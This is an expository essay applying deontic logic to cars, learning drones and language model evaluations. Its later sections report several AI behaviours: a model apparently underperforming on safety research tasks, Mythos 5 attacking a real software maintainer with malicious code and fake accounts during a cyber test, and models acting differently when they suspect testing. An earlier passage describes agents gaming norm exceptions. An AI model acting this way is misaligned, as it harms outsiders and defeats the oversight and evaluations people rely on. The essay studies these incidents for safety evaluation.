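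The car also loses its duty to ensure anything that a crash would prevent, such as reaching its exit. It can still have a duty to reach the exit *unless somebody hits it*, just as the car on the icy road had a duty to change lanes if a gap opened.

The car can guarantee that it yields, but whether it has a duty to yield depends on how we compare the actions. Suppose we add to our example a reckless driver who may hit the car whatever it does, and we give that outcome the value 0. Yielding now ranges from 0 to 8 and not yielding from 0 to 5. The program keeps both actions, so it finds no duty to yield.

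If we instead treat the other driver as an agent and compare the actions case by case, as the dominance ought requires, yielding and not yielding are equally bad when he is reckless. When he isn't, yielding is better, because even the slow queue is worth 6 and getting ahead only 5. The car therefore ought to yield, although it still has no duty to ensure that there is no collision. So part of the trouble comes from the program, not from the meaning of "can". An engineer who gets "no duty" should check whether the program has mixed together cases that depend on other drivers.

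Even the case-by-case comparison doesn't give the car a duty to avoid collisions. One reply is to give it a weaker duty. The car could be obliged not to deliberately ensure a collision, which forbids very little, or to stay able to avoid one. It could also be obliged to ensure that no collision happens as long as others behave reasonably, which is how RSS works. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats assumptions about how others behave as contracts between road users, in which each car may rely on the others to follow the rules and must follow them itself.

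Another reply is to give the duty to all the drivers together. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe collision avoidance as a group task, because both cars have to act to guarantee it. But an engineer usually programs only one of the cars, as in the crossroads example.

The remaining reply is to use probabilities, as *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) have since done for learning agents. Ranking actions by their average results isn't enough, because even the best action may have a tiny chance of ending in a crash and so fail to guarantee safety. The duty itself has to set a limit on the probability of a crash.

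## A delivery drone and other learning agents: obligations under chance

A delivery drone flies past a playground on a windy day. To guarantee that it never enters the playground, it would have to take a long detour on every flight, and in a strong wind even that may not be enough. Its designers may prefer to limit the risk of entering it, which requires probabilities.

Engineers usually model such a machine as a *Markov decision process*. The process has a set of states, such as the drone's possible positions, and in each state the agent can take one or more actions. An action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent receives a numerical reward for every state it enters. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent has no information about the rewards at first. It tries actions and gradually changes its policy to raise its *expected* reward, which is the probability-weighted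 average over all possible outcomes, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose our drone passes the playground on two stretches of its route. On each stretch it can fly close to the fence, with a 20 per cent chance that the wind carries it in, or take a detour without that risk. A flight with two detours is worth 10. Flying close saves time, which adds 6 points on the first stretch and 4 on the second. If the drone's choice depends only on where it is, it has four policies:

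| First stretch, second stretch | Chance of never entering the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close, close | 0.64 | 20 |
| Close, detour | 0.80 | 16 |
| Detour, close | 0.80 | 14 |
| Detour, detour | 1.00 | 10 |

The reward is the same whether or not the drone ends up over the playground.

### Guaranteeing a chance

To state a limit on risk, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, use PCTL, a relative of CTL with probabilities. In this language

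P≥0.75 [always ¬playground]

means that with probability at least 0.75 the drone never enters the playground. Once we fix the drone's policy, only chance is left, so the probability has a definite value. The formula is true under every policy in the table except "close, close".

We can put this formula inside "sees to it" without changing the operator. The drone still has to guarantee something, but it now guarantees a chance. Whether the formula holds depends on the policy, not on how the wind happens to blow. A drone that follows "close, detour" therefore sees to it that it has at least a 75 per cent chance of staying out, even on a history where the wind carries it in. Similarly, the Windy Day Assassin sees to it that his victim will *probably* die, which is at least part of what we wanted to say about him.

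An investigator can't tell from one flight whether the drone respected the limit. After a hundred flights she can make a good guess, because "close, detour" leads into the playground about 20 times and "close, close" about 36 times.

Chances don't combine as guarantees do. A drone that sees to A and sees to B also sees to both. But if it has a 75 per cent chance of staying out of the playground and a 75 per cent chance of delivering the parcel, its chance of doing both may be as low as 50 per cent. Chances also shrink over repeated flights. If the drone only just meets the 75 per cent threshold on each of ten independent flights, it has about a 6 per cent chance of staying out on all ten. Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds may seem arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components and a wider safety case. No such safety case would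 justify a threshold of 75 per cent for a real playground.

### The expected ought

In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced Horty's ranking of actions with one based on averages. The quality Q of an action K at a moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

where m′ ranges over the next moments to which K may lead, and K′ over the actions available there. If no later choice makes a difference, Q(K) is simply the average value of the histories in K. The *expected ought* then works like the dominance ought: the agent ought to see to it that A if every action of the highest quality guarantees A.

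In their example, one action leads to 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its quality is 7.5. The other leads to a second choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble that gives 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The gamble averages 6.8, so the agent would take the 7, and the second action's quality is 7. The first action is therefore better, whereas Horty's ranking would leave the two tied. Fewer ties mean more obligations, and Horty's gambler now ought to gamble whenever his odds are better than even.

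Using "max" in the formula means assuming that the agent will choose well later. This is possibilism, which implies that Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the book review. The assumption is harmless for a drone that has learned the best policy, but wrong for one that has settled for a mediocre policy, because that drone, like the professor, won't always choose well later.

The probabilities describe the drone's surroundings, not what the drone believes about them. In the logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, by contrast, duties depend on the agent's beliefs. If the drone wrongly believes the air is calm, the two logics may give it opposite duties.

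If a history's value is the discounted sum of its rewards, the highest-quality actions are exactly those that are optimal in reinforcement learning, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can find them with a standard algorithm. They then fix each optimal action in turn as the agent's first step and use the model checker PRISM to test whether the outcome holds.

One of the laws they list for the expected ought has a slip that matters here. They describe it as "ought implies can", but print

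⊗[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A]

where ⊗ stands for the expected ought and α for the agent. This formula says that an agent *does* whatever it ought to do. Any agent that takes an action below the best refutes it. The proof in their appendix shows only that some available action guarantees A, which is the ability that "can" requires.

### Having a strategy and following it

The 2022 version evaluates only the next action. In that paper, as long as the policy is open, P≥0.75 means that the probability is at least 0.75 under *every* policy the agent might follow. If our drone flies close on the first stretch, its chance of staying out will be 0.64 or 0.80, depending on what it does on the second. So its first action doesn't see to it that the chance is at least 0.75, because the drone might later choose the option that gives 0.64. The later choice of the car that waited for the van mattered in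 the same way.

An engineer could instead write ¬P<0.75, which means that not every policy falls below 0.75, so at least one reaches it. But this formula expresses an ability, so a duty with this content is only a duty to *stay able* to keep the risk low. The two formulas look almost alike and are easy to confuse.

In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore moved to strategic operators, which evaluate whole policies. Makarova and Abbas explain that, under these operators, a learning agent has an obligation if its optimal policy produces the required outcome, and meets it by acting optimally.

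The phrase "*has a strategy that ensures* the outcome" expresses ability and not agency, so it can't serve as a similar extension of "sees to it". It is true even of a drone that never uses the strategy. Our drone has three policies that respect the limit, and it still has them while it flies close on both stretches.

In *A STIT-extension of ATL*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard use one operator for "there is a strategy" and another for "the agents perform a strategy that ensures it", and show that ATL's ability operator combines the two. Performing such a strategy implies having one, but not the other way round. They evaluate whether an agent is performing a strategy at a state together with a strategy. A history would not be enough, because the same flight fits several policies that differ only in places the drone never reached. Horty had avoided this problem by not allowing the strategic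 operator to be used on its own.

One may doubt whether anybody performs a strategy at a single moment, since somebody who sets out for the railway station may change his mind halfway and go for a beer. Broersen and colleagues answer that we couldn't say he was *committed* to going to the station unless we knew what it meant to carry out that plan. The doubt is weaker for a trained drone, because its policy is stored in its software. While the drone is still learning, though, it may start a flight under one policy and finish it under another.

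### A drone, a pole and a shield

In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested strategic obligations on a simulated delivery drone whose moves succeed 70 per cent of the time. The drone had to stay out of a playground with probability at least 0.75. Its utility was 142 before they changed its policy and about 120 once the policy met the threshold. Meeting the obligation therefore reduced the drone's utility by about 15 per cent, and a designer can weigh that loss against the danger to the children. The loss would be harder to see if the obligation were a penalty within the reward.

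They also checked an agent that balances a pole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The model had 50,000 states, far more than a toy grid, but such a model only approximates the movements of a real pole. A duty that the program finds in the model therefore applies to the real agent only if the approximation is good.

Their third experiment used a *shield*, a separate program that blocks forbidden moves while the agent learns. After they removed the shield, the agent satisfied its obligation with a probability below 0.2. This makes sense, because the agent is never penalized for a move that the shield blocks, so it doesn't learn to avoid that move. Someone who had seen only the shielded agent would have thought that it behaved very well.

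"The drone stays out of the playground" can therefore mean three things:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It does not enter | The drone stays out on this history |
| It has learned not to enter | The risk is low under the policy it has learned |
| It cannot enter | The risk is low, or zero, under every policy open to it |

With a perfect shield, the drone cannot fly into the playground, but its policy may not keep the risk low without the shield. The drone with the changed policy could still fly into the playground, although its policy keeps the risk low. A shield is good protection while it works, but a designer who plans to remove it after training needs a policy that keeps the risk low on its own, and shielded flights are no evidence of that.

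Wang has such differences in mind when observing that a locked door makes a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. But the inability operator of Coalition Logic is too weak for the last row of the table, because it means only that an agent can't *guarantee* an outcome. A drone whose moves succeed 70 per cent of the time can't guarantee that its next move will take it into the playground, so it would count as unable to enter even if it were heading straight for the swings.

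### Reading duties off a reward

In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to find out which obligations a reward implies that nobody wrote down. They imagine a designer who checks that her nurse robot has a duty to help a patient eventually, and is surprised to find that it also has a duty to speed away to the next patient some of the time.

In English, nobody would say that the robot *ought* to speed away. The formula means that the robot's best behaviour, measured by its reward, includes speeding. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that to have an obligation is to try to meet it. A designer can use the expected ought in this sense to find faults in what her reward encourages, and then change the reward.

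Even a small agent can have more than 100,000 such obligations, and most of them are dull. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that learns which ones a designer finds interesting. Four graduate students tested it on a grid with a cliff, rating ten random obligations and then twenty chosen by the program. At the end, they gave the program's top ten an average score of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for ten random ones. Four people are too few to prove much, and the grid raises no ethical questions.

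Most of the random obligations were trivial. One concerned a square that the agent could never enter because it was a wall. Excluding settled outcomes from the definition, as our repaired "ought" does, would remove many of these obligations without anyone having to rate them. It would also remove one that the program had suggested, a duty to keep open a better than 60 per cent chance of reaching the goal, because the agent fulfils that duty whatever its first move.

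Our delivery drone has the same problem as the nurse robot. Its best policy is "close, close", which keeps it out of the playground with probability 0.64. It therefore has no duty to stay out with probability 0.75, but it does have a duty to see to it that it *enters* with probability at least 0.36. These results correctly describe what the reward encourages, but a designer who wants the minimum of 0.75 has to get it from something other than this reward.

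### A second reward that nobody has written

Makarova and Abbas separate an agent's mission from the norms it should respect. A home-care robot may earn its reward by giving medication, helping with a shower and making breakfast as fast as possible. But the fastest order may not be the proper one. Breakfast usually follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let the person linger over her coffee. Putting all these norms into a reward is hard, so Makarova and Abbas write them as formulas.

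In this logic, duties come from maximizing value, so a norm must also come from some value. The proposed solution uses two rewards: an explicit one that describes the mission and an implicit one that belongs to the norm. The agent meets the norm by acting optimally for the implicit reward. Among all the policies that do this, it should choose the one that is best for its mission. This puts duty before mission, as most people would want. It also explains how a drone with a reward for short flights can have a duty to keep out of the playground.

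They never write down the implicit reward, and for our drone they couldn't write it as a reward earned step by step. Suppose that, with some reward for each stretch, the optimal policies were exactly those that respect the limit of 0.75.

1. "Detour, detour" and "detour, close" both respect the limit, so they must earn the same. The second stretch must therefore pay the same whether the drone flies close or not.
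2. "Detour, detour" and "close, detour" both respect it as well, so the first stretch must also pay the same either way.
3. All four policies then earn the same, so "close, close" is optimal too, although it breaks the limit.

A penalty for every entry would make "detour, detour" optimal. The drone would respect the limit, but the penalty would also rule out two policies that the limit allows. Other researchers have proved that step-by-step rewards can't express every requirement in linear temporal logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same holds for PCTL.

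We could instead give each whole history a value, say 1 if the drone flies close at most once and 0 if it does so twice. All three permitted policies are then optimal and "close, close" is not. But we could choose these values only because we had already worked out which policies respect the limit. Makarova and Abbas admit that this is circular, because we need the values to know which histories are best, but we can't assign them without a rule that already identifies the best histories. They recognise that this seems to make the second reward superfluous, and that it conflicts with the basic premise that duties come from values.

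It would be simpler to drop the premise for imposed norms, as one can in van Berkel and Lyon's logic without values. An engineer loses little by treating the limit of 0.75 as a rule that people have made and using the reward to choose among the policies that obey it. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm does this.

### Looking for the best permitted policy

The algorithm improves a policy bit by bit:

1. It starts with a policy that makes the norm as likely as possible to hold.
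2. It goes through the states one at a time. In each, it keeps only the actions that leave a high enough chance of meeting the norm.
3. From these it takes the action with the highest expected reward, and changes the policy if this is an improvement.
4. It stops when a full round changes nothing.

According to Makarova and Abbas, the result is a policy that meets the norm and that no single permitted change can improve. It need not be the best permitted policy. Suppose our drone has arrived at "detour, close", worth 14. "Close, detour" is worth 16, but to get there the drone must change both stretches, one at a time. Changing the first stretch first breaks the limit, and changing the second first lowers the reward to 10, so the drone stays with "detour, close".

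Makarova and Abbas ran into such dead ends on a model of a robot with only six states. In one test the algorithm stopped at a policy worth about 26, when the best permitted one was worth about 79. They then let it sometimes pick a permitted action at random, even a worse one. With a harder norm, which required the robot to reach a goal without first meeting a hazard, doing this 40 per cent of the time worked best. Even then, only 42 of 100 runs found the best permitted policy. Each computation took less than 0.2 seconds, but they could recognise the best policy only because they had listed every possible one, which nobody could do for 50,000 states.

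Makarova and Abbas's printed algorithm can also break the norm. In step 2 it calculates the chance from the drone's current state, not from the start of the flight. Suppose it begins with "detour, detour" and changes the first stretch to "close", which leaves a chance of 0.80. It then tries "close" on the second stretch. The chance from there is also 0.80, so it accepts the change, but the chance for the whole flight is now 0.64. In the next round it would have to go back to a detour on the first stretch, but step 3 prevents this because the reward would fall. The proof that every intermediate policy meets the norm does not cover this case. In their experiments Makarova and Abbas tested the finished policy against the norm, and anyone who uses the method should do the same.

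The algorithm also gives no guidance after a violation. If a state makes the norm impossible to satisfy, the algorithm allows every action there. Once the wind has carried the drone into the playground, "never enters" can no longer be satisfied, so the algorithm allows the drone to keep hovering over the children unless it has a separate duty to leave.

### Taking norms from people

Cignarale still derives obligations from expected value. Others take the norms from people.

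In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little let an agent watch experts who obey the norms. If all the experts take the same action in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, the agent learned faster than with ordinary methods and violated no norms.

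This method infers what one ought to do from what experts do. Scheutz and Little acknowledge the risk that an action may look obligatory when it is simply the best one available. If every expert drone follows the river because it is the shortest way, the learner will conclude that it must follow the river and will keep following it even in a flood. Scheutz and Little also assume that every action succeeds. In a wind that spoils 30 per cent of all moves, an agent may do exactly what the experts did and still end up over the playground.

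*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) combines examples of compliant driving with one written rule. The program learns a number between 0 and 1 for how far each next situation is permitted. In Sulc's simple illustration, a car is waiting at a red light, and driving through on red is still permitted to degree 0.6. The rule "if the light is red, don't move" then holds only to degree 0.4. Training treats the missing 0.6 as an error and lowers the permission. These numbers don't measure how often drivers run the light. The written rule is useful because good drivers never demonstrate the forbidden move, and its absence from the examples doesn't show whether it is forbidden or just unusual. Sulc says that simpler methods often do as well.

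In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) takes the norms from several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each party has an advisor that argues about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns to respect the result as well as to earn its reward. Because the norms have exceptions, an agent may learn to game them, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose the rule lets our drone cross the playground when its battery is nearly empty. A drone rewarded for short flights could then learn to waste power on the way, so that it no longer has a duty to stay out when it reaches the fence.

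## Tests of language models: what a model does, can do and ought to do

We could list the delivery drone's four policies in a table, but nobody can list all the policies of a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Developers and outside evaluators instead set the model tasks, count the outcomes, and conclude that it can or can't do something, or that it does or doesn't do it. They don't use stit logic, so the descriptions of these tests in terms of actions, histories and guarantees are ours.

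### Succeeding if it tried

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They put "try" in quotation marks and devote much of the paper to giving it a precise meaning for language models. Their definition resembles Jaster's account of human ability, which is based on how often an agent succeeds when it intends to.

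We have said that an agent can do something if some action open to it guarantees the result. This definition fits language models badly, partly because it is too generous. Suppose we ask a model for the password to an encrypted file. If every text the model might print counts as an available action, then printing the right password is one of them, so by our definition the model can open the file, much as Schwarz's woman can open the safe. On Harding and Sharadin's definition it can't, because if it tried, it would almost certainly print a wrong password.

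The definition is also too strict. A model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so the same request may produce a working program one time and a faulty one the next. If the action is "try to write the program", it does not guarantee a working program even when the model succeeds 999 times in 1,000, so under this definition the model cannot write the program.

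Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, testers still have to get the model to try. OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matching tasks presented as work on capabilities. According to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model fulfilled about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking list when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were presented as capabilities work. OpenAI has no evidence that the model held back strategically. The model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. On either explanation, a tester who saw only the lower score would underestimate what the model can do.

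### Half the time

The best-known measure of what models can do is the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that tests models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the model the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may need far less than 27 hours itself.

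In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A time horizon is an ability claim with an explicit threshold, which our trees lacked. It also allows a model to have an ability and still fail often. A model with an even chance of completing a task has a 3 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. One failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, just as one lucky throw in Kenny's darts example doesn't show that the player has it.

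However, a model that succeeds at 50 per cent of 27-hour tasks doesn't necessarily have an even chance at each. It might do half of them every time and the other half never. Repeated failure at one task would then be good evidence that the model can't do *that* task, even though its horizon would still be 27 hours. The horizon measures general ability, but users usually want to know whether the model can do a specific task.

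The success threshold matters as well. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the horizons are much shorter if one requires success in 80 per cent of cases. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, partly because few of them carry a penalty for mistakes. Even 80 per cent is too low for a company that wants to leave a model alone with its accounts. But somebody worried about a break-in needs a threshold below 50 per cent, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and can try 20 times without being stopped, has an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once if the attempts are independent.

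The estimates can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model that newer models have since overtaken. Anyone who uses such an estimate to claim that a model cannot do something should use the upper end of the range.

### A fifth kind of statement

A fifth kind of statement is about *tendency*, the probability that an agent does something in a given kind of situation. We need it because we can't learn how often to expect a behavior from "the model can do it" or "the model did it". A tendency in this sense may be as low as one in a million, although in ordinary English "the car tends to change lanes" suggests that it usually does.

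Suppose a model never brings about a certain harm without trying to. Then

chance of doing it = chance of trying × chance of succeeding if it tries

The last factor is ability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, before anyone has set a threshold for "reliably". Here are two invented models:

| | Chance of trying | Chance of succeeding if it tries | Chance of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
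| Model B | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Suppose model A tries to do a certain harm in 50 per cent of runs and succeeds in 1 per cent of those attempts, while model B tries in 1 per cent of runs and succeeds in 50 per cent of those attempts. Both do the harm once in 200 runs, so a tester who counts only completed harm can't tell them apart. Now suppose each has a successor that is just as likely to try but succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. The successor to A does the harm in 40 per cent of runs, and the successor to B in 0.8 per cent.

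### A safety case with an expiry date

Developers increasingly have to argue that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic does so in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers, among other things, *misalignment*, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers don't intend. One supporting claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is a form of "cannot". Two others are closer to "does not": that known misalignment can be expected to do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Other claims concern safeguards, which are supposed to limit the damage if a model misbehaves.

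In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training, which is meant to make the models behave as intended. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication.

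So the reviewers accepted the "cannot" claim but were much less sure of the "does not" claim. Their conclusion was reasonable for July, but it doesn't carry over to a more capable model. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 216 hours, eight times the longest horizon that METR reported in November. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a model would have an even chance of completing the project less than 11 months later, and would reach a one-in-ten chance sooner. A safety case that relies on a "cannot" claim should therefore state the level of ability at which it stops applying.

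METR had relied partly on models' limited capabilities once before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The safety margin those limits provide seems to be shrinking. In its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section of the August 2026 report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

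A case that rests on "does not" needs a different kind of evidence. Testers have to put the model in situations where it could do the harm and see how often it tries. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent runs without misbehaving, yet in a million conversations it would misbehave about 10,000 times. This kind of case can also become outdated. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that a model's tendencies, as well as its capabilities, may change suddenly as models get larger.

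### An attack, and a hundred variations on it

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) found that it did no real-world harm.

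To find out whether this was a one-off, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
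|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's is more reassuring, since that model held back mostly because the attack was off limits. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it is closer to our invented model A, and a more capable version might go further. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

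Even that zero may make the newer Anthropic models look better than they are. They suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that somebody was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this suspicion. Behaving well in a test doesn't establish a general tendency to behave well. GPT-6 Astra's result may make it look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet.

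Tendencies also depend on the moment from which we measure them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of whole runs. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the worst run from a particular point, and the model began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI restarted the run just before the malicious submission, and the model continued the attack in every replay. The three figures count slightly different things, but we would expect this pattern from a tree of possible histories, because many of the histories without an attack are no longer possible by the later moments.

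### What the model did and what it called harmful

AISI's replays also tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In a long task, the software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary, from which the model continues. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

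With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, either by preparing a harmful step or by taking one. When the summary also contained a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model continued in only 3 of 25.

Even a tendency of 100 per cent doesn't imply that an agent can't do otherwise. The model attacked 25 times out of 25, but adding one section to the summary stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays. The model could therefore hold back in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so any objection based on "ought implies can" fails.

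Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

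The replays don't quite show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing wrong and did it anyway, because the model answered the question in one branch and continued the attack in another, both starting from the same moment. Answering a question is also a behaviour, with its own tendencies. Across the models, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they lack the details of the training needed to check this.

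Mythos 5 ought not to have attacked a stranger, whether or not it would have said so when asked. This obligation comes from the limits of the task and the interests of the maintainer. We might find that the model had a duty to attack if we instead derived its obligations from what its training rewarded, as one derives the expected ought for a learning agent.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated confuse these kinds of statement. One was that a proper exercise would never require anyone to attack an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. This infers how things are from how they ought to be. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable and no other way in was open, so the attack was allowed. This infers "may" from "can". Järviniemi and colleagues call both arguments circular, because they assume that the attack was part of the exercise.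 Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured carrying on.

### Who saw to it?

At least three candidates could have seen to the malicious submission: the model, the software that carried out its commands, and the people who set up the test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims any expertise in AI, argues that there is little evidence of models acting of their own volition in incidents of this sort. Even if this is right, the question of which candidate saw to the submission still makes sense, because "sees to it" is about choices and guarantees, not volition.

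It does require a list of the model's available actions, which we could draw up in several ways. If we fix the model's program, its input and the random numbers it uses, only one output is possible, and the model never deliberately sees to anything. If we fix everything but the random numbers, the model only sets probabilities, and chance determines the output. Like the Windy Day Assassin, Mythos 5 then saw to it that an attack was *likely*. For an investigator, it is probably most useful to count every command that the software would accept as an available action. Just before the submission, the model could then submit the code or do something else. Submitting guaranteed that the code reached the project, assuming the connection worked, so the model deliberately saw to the submission. It didn't see to the code's acceptance, which depended on the maintainer and never happened.

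The software had no alternative to passing on whatever command it received, so it didn't deliberately see to anything. AISI's staff did have a choice, and had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, as was usual in such tests. This made the attack possible but didn't guarantee it, since 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, however, both the staff and the model are responsible for the submission, because either could have prevented it.

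An earlier group of incidents is harder to judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model saw to the break-in, in the causal sense, if its command was sure to open a real system. Whether it did so *knowingly* depends on how much evidence it had that the system was real.

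According to a list of criticisms quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. The incidents could be both, because the misconfiguration explains why the model could reach a real system, but not why it continued once there were signs that the system was real.

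Experiments can separate the contributions of the model and its environment by changing one at a time. When AISI changed the model but kept the same scenarios and software, the rate of attempted attacks ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. When it replaced the internet with a simulator, Mythos 5 attacked as before, but no real person was at risk. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Like the drone's shield, this takes an action away from every model AISI tests without changing their tendencies.
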